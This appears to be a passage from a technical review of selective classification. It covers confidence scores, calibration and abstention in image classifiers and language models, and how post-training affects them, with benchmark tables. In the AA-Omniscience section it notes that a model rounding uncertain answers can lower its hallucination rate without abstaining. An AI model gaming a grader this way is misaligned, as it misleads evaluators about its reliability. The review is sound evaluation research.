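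| Classifier | Same hospitals | JSIEC, seven classes | JSIEC, all nine | RFMiD, seven classes | RFMiD, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.748 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.797 | 0.681 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.849 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.876 | 0.681 |
| Average of the three | 0.874 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.834 | 0.680 |

DenseNet-169 ranks its predictions better on RFMiD than on images from its training hospitals under one rule, but much worse under the other. The averaged classifier ranks its predictions best on images from the same hospitals, but DenseNet-169 overtakes it on RFMiD with seven classes, and the four classifiers are almost level with all nine. JSIEC has only 260 usable images, so small differences on it could easily be due to chance. All the figures come from a single training run of each network.

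The threshold results above appear to use all nine classes, since the accuracies without abstention match the nine-class version. This is more realistic because a clinic cannot know in advance which conditions its patients do not have. It also means that the 66.5% on RFMiD depends heavily on how often healthy eyes are mistaken for glaucoma. When the averaged classifier had to choose among glaucoma, healthy and myopia, it classified 56% of RFMiD's healthy eyes as glaucoma.

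Sourav and colleagues had already tested models on JSIEC and RFMiD while developing their method, so they committed in writing to a hypothesis and analysis for REFUGE before computing any predictions on it. Few researchers take this precaution when benchmarking selective classifiers, and the shifted test sets they use have been public for years. Researchers who keep the methods that happen to work on ImageNet-C will gradually fit their choices to its 15 types of corruption.

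A benchmark's designer decides how many shifted images to mix with ordinary ones. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) argue that selective classifiers should be tested on a mix of ordinary images, shifted images of known classes and images of unknown classes, and they propose two margin-based confidence scores for this purpose. Such a test is closer to real use than a test on any one kind of image, but its result depends on the proportions, and no proportions are right for every operator.

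The share of shifted images in a test set can change the comparison considerably, as the experiment with drawings shows. Drawings make up 56% of the set that Xia and colleagues used. The error rate among ResNet-50's accepted images is 1.8% without smoothing and 10.0% with a smoothing strength of 0.3. If only 10% of the inputs were drawings and the operator kept the same thresholds, the two rates would be about 1.2% and 4.5%, calculated from the numbers of accepted images and errors. The smoothed network's error rate would then be less than four times that of the unsmoothed network, instead of more than five times. A benchmark that reports results for ordinary and shifted images separately lets operators make this calculation for their own mix.

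## Language models trained by different pipelines

Language models can abstain too. They generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a softmax gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, often follows. Some developers release checkpoints from several of these stages, so researchers can compare models that share an architecture and pretraining.

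### Confidence scores and refusals

Multiple choice is the format closest to image classification. A researcher shows the model a question with options A to D and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. The most probable letter is the model's answer, and its probability is the confidence score, as with MSP. Because some of the probability goes to other tokens, such as "Sure", Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the confidence becomes 0.60. This normalization raised AUROC by up to 33.1% on their classification tasks.

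Short-answer questions have no fixed list of classes, so researchers use other confidence scores:

- the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities
- the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" when they ask the model whether its answer is correct
- a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high" that the model itself states
- the share of several sampled answers that agree

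A model can also decline to answer in words, for example by writing "I don't know". With a confidence score, the operator can vary the threshold after the model has answered and trace the whole risk-coverage curve. When the model declines in words, training and the prompt have already set the threshold, so a test gives only one pair of coverage and selective risk values. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also distinguishes thresholding a score, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, from a refusal, which is itself an output.

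A model that rarely declines to answer may still contain the information needed for a good ranking. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal states reflect whether a problem has a solution, but the models often fail to abstain when it has none.

### Calibration before and after post-training

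OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made the model's probabilities less well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as part of a wider pattern, in which base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training harms their calibration even when it improves accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, to test six open models before and after instruction tuning. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

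| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
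| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The tuning raises ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template adds another 2.7. The models are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user, by an average of 16 points with the yes-or-no question and 27 points with verbal phrases. Because confidence scores depend on the prompt format, a comparison of two checkpoints should report that format.

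A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank its answers well, so these results don't show that the tuned models are worse at abstaining. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this pattern in chat models. In Xie and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen3 30B is less well calibrated than GLM-4 9B (an ECE of 0.124 compared with 0.025) but ranks its answers slightly better (an AUROC of 0.847 compared with 0.833).

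*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback destroys calibration but preserves the ranking. Using the entropy of the token probabilities as the score, it reports an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599, which is not much better than chance. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores reduces the ECE to 0.021 but does not improve the ranking. These figures were measured after post-training, so the base model's AUROC is also needed to tell whether post-training preserved the ranking.

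### Ranking after different kinds of post-training

Xie and colleagues compared three training methods on identical data, much as other experiments change one ingredient of an image classifier's training recipe. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct further by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and by DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. SFT raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less reliable.

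They explain the difference by the training objectives. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is correct with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The cross-entropy loss of SFT is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns 1 point for a correct answer and gives A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

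which is highest at $q=1$. Rewards therefore push the model towards certainty even when the evidence is weak. This explains overconfidence better than poor ranking, which results only if the probabilities move at different rates or become too close to tell apart.

The gain from SFT probably overstates what ordinary instruction tuning would achieve. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included the question "Is this answer correct?", so SFT trained the confidence score directly. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can repair a ranking but doesn't show how each method would affect a base model.

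Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, also started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three versions on the same mathematics problems. The first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a larger model's correct solutions. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained generates its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

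The confidence score measures how peaked the model's probabilities for the first token were, before it wrote anything. AUROC measures how well this score separated problems the model would solve by majority vote from those it wouldn't. The last two columns give the accuracy of a majority vote over all sampled solutions and over only the most confident 10%, where confidence is averaged over each whole solution.

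| Version | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | AUROC before reasoning, mean of four tests | Accuracy, all vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.613 | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.580 | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.255 | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.734 | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, distillation gives the best ranking and reinforcement learning the worst. Reinforcement learning's AUROC of 0.255 on MATH500 is far below chance, so the score is informative but ranks answers in the wrong order. Reversing the order would give 0.745, slightly better than distillation. A few labelled examples could correct this, but anyone comparing the models on the unchanged score would attribute the poor result to the training.

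After reasoning, only the version trained by reinforcement learning gains much from using its confidence scores in the vote. But the vote compares several solutions to the same problem, while a selective classifier must decide which problems to answer, so scores that help with the first task may not help with the second. The mean AUROC also gives small tests such as AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, as much weight as MATH500, which has 500.

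Changing the reward can make the confidence score itself part of the training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and compared AURC:

| Training | Confidence score | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | stated by the model | 0.60 |
| RLVR: reward for correct answers | stated by the model | 0.56 |
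| RLCR: reward that also counts calibration | stated by the model | 0.51 |
| SFT on answers | agreement among eight samples | 0.51 |
| RLSR: the paper's own method | stated by the model | 0.44 |

AURC depends on accuracy, so these figures alone don't show how much of each gain comes from ranking. In the SFT row, both the training and the score also change. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found the opposite for RLCR, which had worse AUROC and AUGRC than the untrained baseline on every model tested. That baseline's confidence seems to come from grouping sampled answers by meaning, not from a stated percentage. If so, the two papers compare RLCR with baselines of different strength.

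### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals instead of ranking. It tests 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some lack necessary details, and others have no known answer. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for more information or pointing out the false premise also counts as abstaining.

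To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention was 24% worse on average in the reasoning models. It was worse even on mathematics and science questions, although s1.1 answered the answerable ones more accurately than Qwen 2.5 32B did. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

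The Tülu 3 checkpoints, which start from Llama 3.1 8B, can be used to compare successive training stages. Recall mostly rose during SFT and DPO, but on questions with missing context it dropped sharply during SFT. The final stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results at 70B.

These pairs hold architecture and pretraining fixed, but they do not show that the ranking got worse. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without much loss of precision. Both findings suggest that part of the problem is that the threshold for answering is set too low. Unanswerable questions are also a special case, like images of unknown classes, because a model could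 recognise them well and still be unable to tell which of its answers to ordinary questions are wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

Public leaderboards also compare refusals. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in 2025 as a test of factual knowledge without tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a prompt that tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of these four grades, then

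$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

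Such a rate does not measure ranking. For the ten predictions from the first section, moving the threshold changes the rate but leaves the confidence scores and their AUROC of 0.76 the same.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0% | 30 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 50 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 40 |

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score is 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The net score penalises excessive caution, but it still measures performance at only a single threshold.

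The published figures are enough to roughly estimate coverage and selective risk for three of the models. The estimates below ignore partially correct answers. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate.

| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
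| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4.5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |

All three points could lie on one risk-coverage curve. Going from Argon to Carbon adds answers that are about 80% correct, and going from Carbon to Opus adds answers that are about 35% correct, a pattern that a single model could produce if its threshold for answering were gradually lowered. Argon may rank its answers better than Opus, or it may just have a higher threshold. Likewise, the rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could mean worse ranking or a lower threshold.

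AUROC would help settle the question because it does not depend on the threshold. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses it this way for scores that predict whether a question is answerable. On the reading test SQuAD, changing the negative training examples raised AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for a Qwen model and from 0.904 to 0.934 for a Gemma model, and changing the threshold could not have produced these gains.

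A leaderboard could collect the necessary data by asking for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis already does this in the prompt for another of its tests, HLE-Diamond, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but it reports only the share of correct answers.

### Answer length and grading

An image classifier's prediction can be checked directly against the label, but a language model's short answer needs a grader, whose mistakes can favour one confidence score over another. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a factor that biases both the grader and the confidence score distorts AUROC rankings. They found that answer length had this effect in tests of eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four models and four datasets.

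For example, suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L, a grader that measures word overlap, gives this correct answer only 0.29 out of 1, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the confidence (the product of these probabilities) is 0.53 for the long answer and 0.9 for "Paris" alone. The grader marks the long answer as wrong and its confidence is low, so the confidence score appears to have detected an error. Post-training can make answers longer or more conversational, so it can change the measured AUROC even if it doesn't change which questions the model answers correctly.

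Santilli and colleagues found that language models used as graders were the least biased by length. These graders still make mistakes, and the one in AbstentionBench agreed with human judgement on 88% of a sample. If it misclassified abstentions and answers equally often, a true 20-point difference in recall would be measured as about 15 points. If it misclassified one model's responses more often because of their style, it could create a difference where none exists.

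Hallucination rates in AA-Omniscience also depend on how partial answers are graded. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question whose correct answer is 24.8 and for which "25" counts as partially correct. A model that rounds when it is unsure can therefore lower its hallucination rate without abstaining. The current version, 1.1, has a different grading model and 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

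### Counterparts to the image results

Several findings on image classifiers also appear in these studies of language models. Calibration and ranking can diverge, a change in training alone can alter the ranking, and the order of two checkpoints can depend on the confidence score. The evidence on distillation is mixed. On-policy distillation improved the ranking before reasoning, in line with the survey by Galil and colleagues, but SFT on a larger model's solutions, also a form of distillation, did not.

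The evidence for other findings does not extend to post-trained language models. The closest test of label smoothing used the film-review classifier of Xia and colleagues, which is not a post-trained language model. The normalisation that Xie and colleagues use only removes the influence of tokens outside the permitted answers, so its success is not evidence for or against the logit normalisation of Cattelan and Silva. Thresholds also remain untested under distribution shift, since Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, and Li and colleagues used only mathematics.

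Variation between training runs is also harder to judge than in the best image experiments, which average several runs, because Li and colleagues compare one checkpoint per training method. Choi and colleagues found that runs of a single language-model recipe varied widely, so a difference between two checkpoints may not be due to the training methods.
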